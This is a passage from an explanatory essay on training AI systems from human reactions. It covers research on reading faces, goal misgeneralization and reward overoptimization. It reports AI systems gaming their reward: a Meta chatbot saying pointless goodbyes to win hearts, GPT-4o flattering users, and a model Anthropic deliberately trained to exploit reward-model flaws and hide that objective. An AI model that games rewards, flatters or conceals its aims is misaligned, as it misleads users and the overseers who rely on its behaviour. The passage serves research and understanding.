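Visitors exaggerated their expressions when they thought the machine was using them, and competition also made faces livelier. Accuracy was lowest for ordinary faces, the kind a webcam would record while someone asks a tax question. Asking people to be expressive improves the signal but turns implicit feedback into deliberate teaching.

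Li and colleagues then simulated what the character would have learned from the predicted keypresses. In the three conditions with lower accuracy, the predictions trained the character only slightly better than random feedback did. In the most expressive condition, the character scored around 10 points, compared with about 20 for perfect predictions of the same two keys. Predictions can therefore be well above chance and still train the character poorly. The simulation may exaggerate the problem, since it replayed recorded games in which the character had been learning from the real keypresses.

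The network predicted approval, which wasn't the same as success in the game. Some visitors eventually began teaching the character to do things like pick up mushrooms, which earned no points and lowered its score by slowing it down. If the designer wanted a high score, their approval would be a proxy, but it would be much closer to the intended meaning if the designer wanted the character to do what its trainer wished.

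### What someone is reacting to

In the taxi experiment, reactions were likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event, when observers could see it coming, and 3.6 seconds after it. A system that attributes each smile to whatever is happening at that moment will often reward the wrong thing.

Li and colleagues used a method that divides the credit for each keypress among recent actions. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of a delay of $x$ seconds. An action that took place between $a$ and $b$ seconds before the feedback receives

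$$c = \int_a^b f(x)\,dx$$

Suppose 60 percent of the woman's reactions come within a second of their cause and another 30 percent come in the second after that. When she smiles, the assistant gives 60 percent of the credit to what she read in the last second and 30 percent to what she read in the second before that. Over many smiles, the sentences that please her will accumulate the most credit.

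This method assumes that the user is reacting to the assistant. If a friend's message made her smile, the method will wrongly credit the assistant's last few sentences. In the museum, each keypress marked the moment of feedback and showed that the visitor was responding to the game. Li and colleagues point out that people outside such a setting may smile for reasons unrelated to the machine, and they did not think their system was ready for a live test.

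Candon and colleagues studied a harder case, in which people were busy with their own task. They recorded 194 people playing *Space Invaders* with a computer-controlled partner that came to help either early or late in the game. A player might grimace at the partner or at their own bad shot. The researchers did not tie pay to the score or ask anyone to be expressive. They predicted which partner each player preferred, with and without webcam data, and their results suggest that reactions can add to what players report in a survey. The study is closer to everyday use than the taxi experiment, but the predictions also drew on survey answers, and the researchers had to exclude 166 of their 360 recruits, some because the webcam had captured too little.

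Candon and colleagues also cite evidence that people give a robot fewer nonverbal signals when no other person is present. Someone alone with a chat assistant may show little on her face even if she feels strongly about the answer.

### The question the labeller answers

If annotators label the reactions, the result also depends on what the designers ask them. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), using made-up rules about office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in online forums. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in the rule for meals.

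Annotators in the descriptive group judged whether each of three features was present in an item, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if an annotator found any of the features. Annotators in the normative group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it. For each rule, twenty people in each group labelled each of 2,000 items.

The descriptive labels produced more violations, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The difference was less than 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. It remained even when the descriptive group had some context, such as that the clothes were for an office or school.

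Models trained on the descriptive labels also wrongly reported violations more often than models trained on people's direct judgements. Balagopalan and colleagues found that using the wrong kind of label reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20 to 40 percent label noise or throwing away 50 to 95 percent of the data. They suggest that people give someone the benefit of the doubt when a mistaken judgement could do harm, and treat a mistaken description as less serious. Their experiments did not test this explanation directly.

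For the tax assistant, "Is she smiling?", "Is she pleased?" and "Did the answer serve her?" are different questions about the same video. Annotators could answer the first accurately and still produce poor labels for the last. The experiments on rules don't show whether such labels would be too generous or too harsh, because people may not judge help the way they judge violations. Either way, a more capable learner wouldn't correct the mismatch just by fitting the labels better. It would need other evidence of what the designers meant to ask.

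### How well models read social cues

Software could already recognise facial movements fairly well in 2017, but recognising a movement is easier than interpreting it. According to Barrett and colleagues, programs agreed with expert coders more than 90 percent of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest using everyday images, accuracy was below 83 percent.

In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested whether AI models could interpret social interactions as people do. As Popular Science reported in *AI still can't beat humans at reading social cues*, volunteers watched three-second videos of two people and rated them on questions such as whether the pair were facing each other and whether the interaction seemed positive. The volunteers mostly agreed with one another. The researchers had more than 350 AI models predict the ratings, and none of the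 types tested matched the volunteers' consistency. Language models generally did better than image and video models, but they worked from captions written by people, who had already identified some of what the videos showed.

Most of those models were openly available, and some were several years old. The test did not include the newest models that OpenAI and Anthropic had at the time, and it predates those of late 2026. Its results are a baseline for measuring progress, but a poor guide to what a leading model can now infer from a face.

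The volunteers' ratings were also judgements by observers, so a model could match them perfectly and still be wrong about what the people in the videos felt. Barrett and colleagues raise the same problem about emotion research, where "accuracy" often means agreement between one person's judgement and another's.

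## Which of the patterns that fit the labels a trained system follows

Suppose the designers solved these problems with reading people, so that every smile in their data came from someone the answer had helped and every frown from someone it hadn't. Several patterns would still fit the data perfectly, and the labels alone couldn't determine which one the trained system follows.

An early example comes from image recognition, where one classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues described such cases as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that works on the training data but fails elsewhere. The same year, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called the underlying condition underspecification, in which many patterns explain the training data equally well. Researchers have since built experiments in which two patterns give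 the same answers throughout training but different answers afterwards.

### A smiling face and the word "HAPPY"

In 2022, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of the company Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a set of pictures of faces with a word written across each one. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". A classifier could fit these labels by following either the expression or the word. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, which introduced the pictures, suggests that an ordinary neural network might follow the word because it is more prominent, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

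As in Yudkowsky's reversed tank story, neither choice is wrong in itself. HappyFaces therefore requires two classifiers, one for each pattern. Methods can also use unlabelled pictures, some of which are mixed, showing a smiling face with the word "SAD" or an unsmiling one with "HAPPY". A person can then choose between the two classifiers by labelling a single mixed picture.

The score is the two classifiers' average accuracy on equal numbers of all four combinations. If both followed the word, they would average 75 percent, because one would always be right and the other half the time. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5 percent when a tenth of the unlabelled pictures were mixed.

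*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts by training two classifiers on the same labels. It then finds the unlabelled examples on which they already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples. This can amplify a small accidental difference between the classifiers until they follow two distinct patterns.

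The researchers tested the new method on photographs of land birds and water birds, in which the background usually matched the bird. A classifier trained in the ordinary way identified 84.7 percent of the birds correctly, but only 51.1 percent in the hardest combination of bird and background. The better of two settings of the method raised these figures to 92.8 and 70.9 percent. They used labelled test pictures to choose the classifier for birds, so the scores depend on someone being able to make that choice. The method can also fail if the classifiers learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

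For the tax assistant, the useful unlabelled cases would be conversations in which a user smiled at a wrong answer. The developers wouldn't need to identify these conversations in advance, but whoever chose between the classifiers would have to recognise that the answer was wrong.

### Running past the coin

CoinRun shows which pattern ordinary training selects, which HappyFaces doesn't. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A crude program that kept moving right, with some random jumps, got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind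 it.

Armstrong and colleagues then let an agent explore 50 of the new levels without any reward. An earlier version of the method for separating classifiers produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. An agent that pursued both got the coin 65.42 percent of the time. This rose to 71.70 percent when a person could choose the right goal after seeing one picture for each. Unlike the standard agent, these agents had also learned from the new levels, so practice may explain part of their gain over it.

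Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. The reward had not favoured colour over shape, so the agent's preference for colour came from its inductive bias.

### How much variety it takes

A little variety in training can change the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. An agent trained in mazes needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find cheese in the upper right corner, then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger area around that corner. The agent kept relying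 on location until the area was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in each training case lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases distinguish the proxy from the goal. An agent that always follows the proxy does perfectly on the rest, so

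$$V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{proxy}} \le \alpha$$

where $V$ is the average reward. Suppose an accountant supplies the reward, and in one tax question out of a hundred the correct answer is one the user won't like. An assistant that always gives the pleasing answer loses at most 1 percent of the possible reward. If training stops within 2 percent of the best result, it may never correct this.

In their experiments, a simulated mouse moved through three kinds of maze. In two of them, a mouse given ordinary training followed the proxy unless about 10 percent of the levels distinguished the proxy from the goal. In the third, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The 2 percent that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply generally.

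Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing training levels by the agent's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best possible result:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level and $\pi$ is the agent's policy. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere. Training on more of those levels teaches it to go for the cheese. The paper proves that if training gets close enough to the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent can't go badly wrong by following a proxy in any level the training could have chosen. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked when only 1 percent of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. In the most complex maze, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

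The proof and the experiments assume that the reward is right in the cases that matter. An accountant's verdict could meet that condition, but a smile often wouldn't. If a user smiles at a wrong answer, the assistant gets the full reward and its regret is zero. The method would then ignore that question and concentrate on the ones where the assistant didn't get a smile.

### Whether pretraining favours human concepts

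Designers can't prepare a test case for every proxy, so a lot depends on which patterns a system tends to learn. Some researchers expect good learners to converge on the categories people use, an idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Knowing that something is a tree, for example, helps predict its roots, its leaves and whether it will still be there tomorrow, so the category would help any system that has to predict a great deal with limited memory.

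Being pleased is probably a useful category too, because pleased people speak and act differently afterwards. Combining pleased people with molecular smiley faces in one category would hardly improve predictions, so a learner would be unlikely to form it.

Daniels and colleagues rely on this idea. Their method draws category boundaries where there are few examples, assuming that the boundaries of human concepts lie there too. The resulting classifiers matched recognisable human concepts on various image and language tests. But the researchers had built most of those tests around two clear human concepts, so the results can't show how often a learner would learn a concept people don't have instead of a human one.

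The hypothesis is also less help when both candidates are natural, as pleasing someone and serving them are.

Pretraining, the first stage of training on a large and varied body of data, affects how a model generalises from human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models with openly available weights and found that the models' values differed significantly depending on the language model each was built on. The researchers then trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data, and the differences remained. They traced these differences back to the pretrained models.

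That supports the idea that what a model learns from new labels depends partly on what it learned before. It is also some evidence against the stronger claim that good learners converge, because base models from different developers led to different values. The models could still share most of their concepts and differ only in which ones they rate highly.

*One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, gives a more direct reason for doubt. They found that five high-quality reward models, including the best available, still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Some also favoured the style of particular language models. Pretraining had not prevented these biases. Some may have come from the labels, though, since the people who rate answers may like long or flattering ones.

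Evidence from models that process both images and text is mixed. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two such models on examples with misleading cues. The more varied the cues were, the better the models handled kinds of cue they hadn't seen in fine-tuning. This suggests that a pretrained model can learn something general about avoiding shortcuts. However, the models' accuracy fell on examples without misleading cues, so they may have learned a new shortcut instead.

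### A bundle of habits

A trained system might not follow any single pattern. In 2022, AI safety researchers debated this online, starting from a case much like Hibbard's. An engineer watches an AI agent through a webcam and presses a reward button whenever its activities make her smile, and training continues until the agent is generally intelligent. The question was what the agent would then aim at.

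Two common answers were that the agent would seize the button or paralyse her face into a smile. The researcher who asked the question thought that both answers assumed too much, because nobody had shown that training would give the agent one dominant aim. He expected the agent to learn a collection of habits, each triggered by situations like those in which it had earned a reward. For example, the agent might tell a joke whenever it was near a person.

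A tax assistant of this kind might reassure worried users, agree to small deductions and end conversations with a friendly goodbye. Its answer to an unfamiliar question would depend on which earlier conversations the question resembled. It could give harmful advice without planning to maximise smiles.

Critics objected that training favours compact solutions. In a simplified version of their argument, a network has $n$ adjustable bits, and a certain way of behaving requires $k$ of them to have exact values. The other bits can take any value, so the share of all possible settings that produce this behaviour is

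$$\frac{2^{n-k}}{2^n} = 2^{-k}$$

A solution that needs 100 exact bits therefore has about a million times as many settings as one that needs 120. The critics argued that a general planner with a simple aim needs far fewer bits than a long list of separate habits, so training is much more likely to find the planner. They didn't conclude that its aim would be smiles, because other simple aims could fit the rewards equally well.

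Defenders of the habit view replied that planning everything from scratch takes more computation than using stored habits. They added that training doesn't choose settings at random, and the solutions it finds easily need not be the ones with the shortest description. They also argued that a compact system could have different aims in different situations if one general rule produced them all. Another participant pointed out that early habits can last. Once a habit earns most of the available reward, the agent uses it often and keeps reinforcing it, so a slightly better alternative may never replace it.

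One researcher mostly agreed with the critics but expected general planners with simple aims to appear only after training on a great many different tasks. He thought an agent trained only to get smiles was more likely to develop habits. Another participant thought a pretrained language model might behave differently, because it would already have read about AIs rewarded for making people smile. It might begin by acting out those stories, and the engineer's button would reinforce whichever ones worked.

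Some of Langosco and colleagues' results fit the habit view. Their CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and the two learned different proxies. The estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right, away from where the estimates were highest.

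In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, it collected far more than it needed. It sometimes tried to collect the on-screen icons showing the keys it already had. But these agents were small networks, each trained from scratch on a single game, so their behavior is weak evidence about a large model with experience of many tasks.

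### Predicting the rater

Predicting what the person giving the labels will say is a simple aim that fits them especially well. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, described this possibility in a report on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. A model trained on their answers could learn to report either whether the diamond is there or what someone watching the camera would believe. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, a model that had learned the first would report the theft, and a model that had learned the second would report that the diamond was still there.

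Suppose annotators check 1,000 tax answers and make 50 mistakes. A model that reports the truth matches 950 of their labels, while one that predicts the annotators perfectly matches all 1,000. More labels from the same annotators would increase the second model's lead. If the developers corrected all 50 mistakes and the annotators would now give the corrected answers themselves, the two models would only tie.

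Predicting the rater is harder to rule out than following a word on a picture. Developers can add a few new pictures in which "HAPPY" and a smile don't appear together, but a perfect model of the rater would predict every label the rater gives. To rule out predicting the rater, they need cases where the rater would be wrong and someone else knows the truth.

Reporting the truth may still be easier to learn than predicting an annotator. To predict her, a model must have learned what she knows and where she makes mistakes, and often the tax rules as well. But a language model has already learned a lot about what people believe, so predicting her may require little extra learning.

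Daniels and colleagues tried to separate the two patterns using tests designed by other researchers. In one, also about a diamond in a vault, sensors were always accurate in the labelled examples, but in the unlabelled ones an AI agent could tamper with the sensors to hide a bad outcome. The method for finding disagreements came within 1 percent of the best existing technique at telling real successes from faked ones, even without sensor readings for the unlabelled examples. But the researchers had specified that wherever the method's two classifiers disagreed, the one tracking the real outcome should report failure. Developers training an AI on smiles would need to know something similar about how smiles can mislead.

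### A model trained to please its reward model

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately produced a language model that aimed at high ratings (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They started with 52 invented flaws in reward models. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher ratings to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong, and lower ratings to answers that advised people to see a doctor.

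The researchers had a model write articles, memos and other documents that described these flaws as real, then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on those documents. This barely changed its answers. Next they trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws, first with example answers and then with rewards. They removed example answers in which any of the other five could have applied, and the reward did not depend on those five.

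Training on the 47 flaws also made the model exploit the other five much more often. One of the five was a supposed preference for poems that end by discussing themselves. The model had read about this preference but had never been rewarded for writing such poems, so learning only a list of rewarded habits would not explain why it started writing them.

A further test used flaws that were not in the original documents. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new flaw in reward models, such as a preference for unnecessary code blocks. They then asked about a different article, for instance one on solar panels, and the model sometimes put its answer in code blocks. To check that it wasn't copying any preference it read about, the researchers also tried articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians. The model followed the preferences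 of reward models more often, a difference that had been close to zero before training on the 47 flaws.

When Marks and colleagues left out the documents about the flaws, the same training produced much less of this behaviour, so what the model had read about its rater influenced which pattern it learned from the rewards. The experiment shows that a language model can learn to aim at whatever its rater likes. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the documents described the flaws explicitly and the researchers rewarded the model for exploiting dozens of them.

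Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and found that the form of training also mattered. The model went on to exploit flaws they had left out of its training when they trained it on pairs of answers, one with a high reward and one with a low reward, but not when they trained it only to imitate high-reward answers.

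Sheshadri and colleagues also studied the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features. One feature was active both when the model exploited several different flaws, such as by adding film recommendations or urging people to vote, and when it read the documents describing the flaws. This suggests that the behaviours share a mechanism. However, the feature was also active on chemistry terms and other technical material, and the researchers didn't show that it causes the behaviour.

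After training their model to hide its objective, Marks and colleagues also asked four teams to identify it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. A researcher on one of them needed only 90 minutes. The fourth team could only ask the model questions, and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work.

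## What happened when systems were optimised for real reactions

Marks and colleagues deliberately rewarded their model for exploiting flaws in its rater. Developers who train on smiles or hearts can get a similar result by accident. A reaction model may be accurate on the answers a chatbot usually gives but wrong about the few it scores highest, and training pushes the chatbot towards those few. Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a good recogniser of happiness would stay accurate under such training. Developers have since trained systems on people's smiles, hearts and thumbs-up, so there is now some evidence on how long a proxy stays accurate.

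### Sketches trained on faces

Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws simple pictures of things like cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. In a pilot, seven people rated 30 sketches on camera. Higher ratings went with looks of contentment (a correlation of 0.58) and amusement (0.55), while lower ratings went with concentration, which shows as frowning (−0.58), and sadness (−0.41).

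A webcam recorded 28 people as they looked at 334 sketches made by Sketch RNN, a model that turns a list of 128 numbers into a drawing. Software measured each expression against that person's average face. The researchers trained one network to predict viewers' expressions from each sketch's numbers, and another to adjust the numbers so that the predicted expression became happier. They had fewer than 70 examples for each kind of sketch.

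Viewers' facial expressions were a noisy measure of their reactions to the sketches. People smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings and at their own image on the webcam feed. One viewer smiled broadly at a scribble. People also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen in a session.

The training worked anyway. In double-blind tests, 76 people showed more amusement and less sadness at sketches from the new model than at those from the original. In another test, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches and picked the new model's 62 percent of the time (2,843 to 1,770). Its cats had larger, smiling faces with whiskers, and its rhinoceroses were recognisable, whereas the original model's were often close to scribbles.

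A likely reason is that much of the noise was unrelated to the drawing. Someone who smiles at her own face on the screen does so whichever cat is beside it, so her smile makes the data less informative without favouring any kind of cat. The smiling cats are harder to interpret, because people may have smiled at them for being better drawn or because people tend to return a smile, and the experiment didn't separate the two.

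The task also favoured Hibbard's side. The researchers wanted sketches that people like, and viewers can tell whether they like a sketch, whereas the woman with the tax question can't tell whether her answer is right. The optimisation was weak too, because the new model could only choose among drawings that Sketch RNN could already make.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues worked with a much rarer reaction, the heart, which users of Meta's chatbot leave on about 0.1 percent of its messages. They trained the reaction model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10 percent so that the model had enough hearts to learn from. Given a new message with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85 percent of the time.

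The researchers then tested whether the model could predict how a new chatbot would change the number of hearts users gave. They had it score ten versions, none trained directly to get hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the later changes in hearts from real users. That is very good for a proxy, but it only shows that the model predicted hearts well when no chatbot was being trained to score well on it.

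There was some evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction. New users whose share of hearted messages was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still using the chatbot in their second week. But the reaction model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues thought it would probably help only with tone and style.

They trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight of the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In all three, the reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the reward for safety had a weight of 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

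| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to about 19 percent. The interval for the larger gain is 19 to 37 percent. Han and colleagues report that helpfulness scores fell by 4 and 16 percent. The scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' choices between answers. Zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so the direction of the change means more than the percentage.

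At the higher weight, the chatbot began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye and wished them a fantastic rest of the day, and did so again each time they typed more. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so the chatbot had learned to say goodbye. The researchers call this reward hacking.

### How much the farewells explain

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, which makes it possible to estimate how much of the 28 percent came from saying goodbye.

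Let $h$ be the heart rate of an average message. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent, which is about 2.08 extra farewells in every 100 messages. If each of them got hearts at a rate of $2h$ where an ordinary message would have got $h$, the overall rate rose by

$$0.0208 \times (2h - h) = 0.0208\,h$$

That is about 2 percent, so the farewells explain roughly 2 of the 28 points. At the lower weight, the same calculation gives 1.3 of the 9.7 points. Both estimates assume that a farewell from the new chatbot was as popular as one in the training data, and that the extra farewells didn't change how often people put hearts on other messages. Pointless goodbyes were probably less popular than the farewells in the training data. For farewells to explain the whole increase, each extra one would have needed to receive hearts at more than 14 times the average rate.

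Most of the gain therefore came from something else, most likely warmth. Han and colleagues read samples of the replies and found them more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and sentiment-analysis software also scored them as more positive. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The replies stayed about the same length, so the extra hearts didn't come from writing more.

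Both versions with a heart reward also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version without one. That may matter because Han and colleagues counted hearts per prompt. Suppose people leave one heart at the end of a conversation with ten replies. If the chatbot ends the conversation after eight, the rate rises by 25 percent even though nobody has left an extra heart.

The value of the added warmth depends on what people came for. A warmer chatbot may be better for someone who wants company, and then the extra hearts mean roughly what the designers hoped. But a cheerful tone doesn't affect whether the woman with the tax question can deduct the desk. The live test measured hearts, so it doesn't show how many of the extra ones came from people who were better served and how many came from people who just liked the tone.

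### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version.

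OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement, first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy. The company believed the changes had together weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought users' ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

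People often overstate how strongly this episode shows that training on thumbs-up produces flattery. OpenAI hedged nearly every causal claim, and its account doesn't compare the update with an otherwise identical one that lacked the thumbs reward, so readers can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The company also said the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

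The updated model generally did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures are closely related to the reward itself, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on them.

OpenAI's launch checks did not test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the signals from users were positive, and later described this as "the wrong call".

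Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and give more weight to testers' impressions. Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. OpenAI also planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback.

The short statement promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction as well, as Hibbard had proposed in 2004. But long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. Han and colleagues found that a very long-term signal, such as whether someone keeps using the chatbot, can be much harder to predict from a particular reply than whether that reply will get a heart.

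### Agreement in preference data

OpenAI's explanation assumes that people who rate answers favour agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this tendency in three large collections of human choices between answers. The choices in HH-RLHF came from crowdworkers hired by Anthropic, those in Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and those in Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. A language model judged how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

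| | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

People favoured agreement, but only slightly, and often when the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or personal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the annotators for Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple story that human feedback teaches models to flatter. However, they didn't train a model on these choices, and a slight preference can have a large effect once a model is optimised for it.

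Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when that happens. If a policy $\pi$ starts from $\pi_0$ and maximises the reward $r$ minus $\lambda$ times its drift, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore makes agreement more common whenever agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\lambda}$ than correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, this comes down to which group has the higher average reward.

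The figures from Chatbot Arena show how much the strength of optimisation matters. When two answers differed in how far they agreed with the user, people chose the more agreeable one 28.4 times for every 19.8 times they chose the other, odds of 1.43. A standard reward model would turn that into a score difference of $\ln 1.43 \approx 0.36$. Suppose the assistant agrees with users' claims 20 percent of the time before training, and the answers differ in no other way. Training raises this to 26 percent at $\lambda = 1$, and to 60 percent with stronger optimisation, at $\lambda = 0.2$. The same calculation for Community Alignment gives only 29 percent at $\lambda = 0.2$. This is a rough illustration, because it treats valid and invalid claims alike.

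Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on questions in which the user expressed or defended a mistaken belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the answers that went along with the mistake had a higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of several new answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. The increase was larger when there were more answers to pick from. So optimising for human preferences can also make a model more honest where the people who supplied those preferences favoured the correction.

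They also suspect, but haven't tested, that the problem is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because raters who share a misconception will reward an answer that confirms it. The asker is also the rater when a ChatGPT user clicks the thumbs-up, and when the woman smiles at a wrong answer about her desk.

Preference data can't be the only cause. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models across five families, ranging from base models, which have only had pretraining, to the versions released to the public. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and sometimes added a remark such as "I think the answer is B". These remarks already shifted the answers of every base model, and a claim from a professor shifted them more than one from an unreliable source.

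Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When the user replied that an answer didn't seem right, the base models mostly stuck to their answers. Every later version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, including versions that had learned only from example answers and had not yet been trained on preferences.

Sycophancy can also come from AI graders, which some developers use in place of people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded validating the user's views. A small model trained on instructions that stressed these values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for instructions that stressed the opposite. The researchers had picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause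 trouble. Another 20, chosen at random, had mixed effects. Putting a profile of the user before the question had a larger effect without any training, adding an average of 7 points across 14 models.

### The curve of over-optimisation

Meta's heart reward and the GPT-4o update both fit Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how its gold score changed.

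They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$ and found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

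The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how much the true score initially gains per unit of distance from the start, and $\beta$ is how fast that gain shrinks. For best-of-$n$, the number of answers $n$ determines the distance $d$ through $d^2 = \log n - (n-1)/n$.

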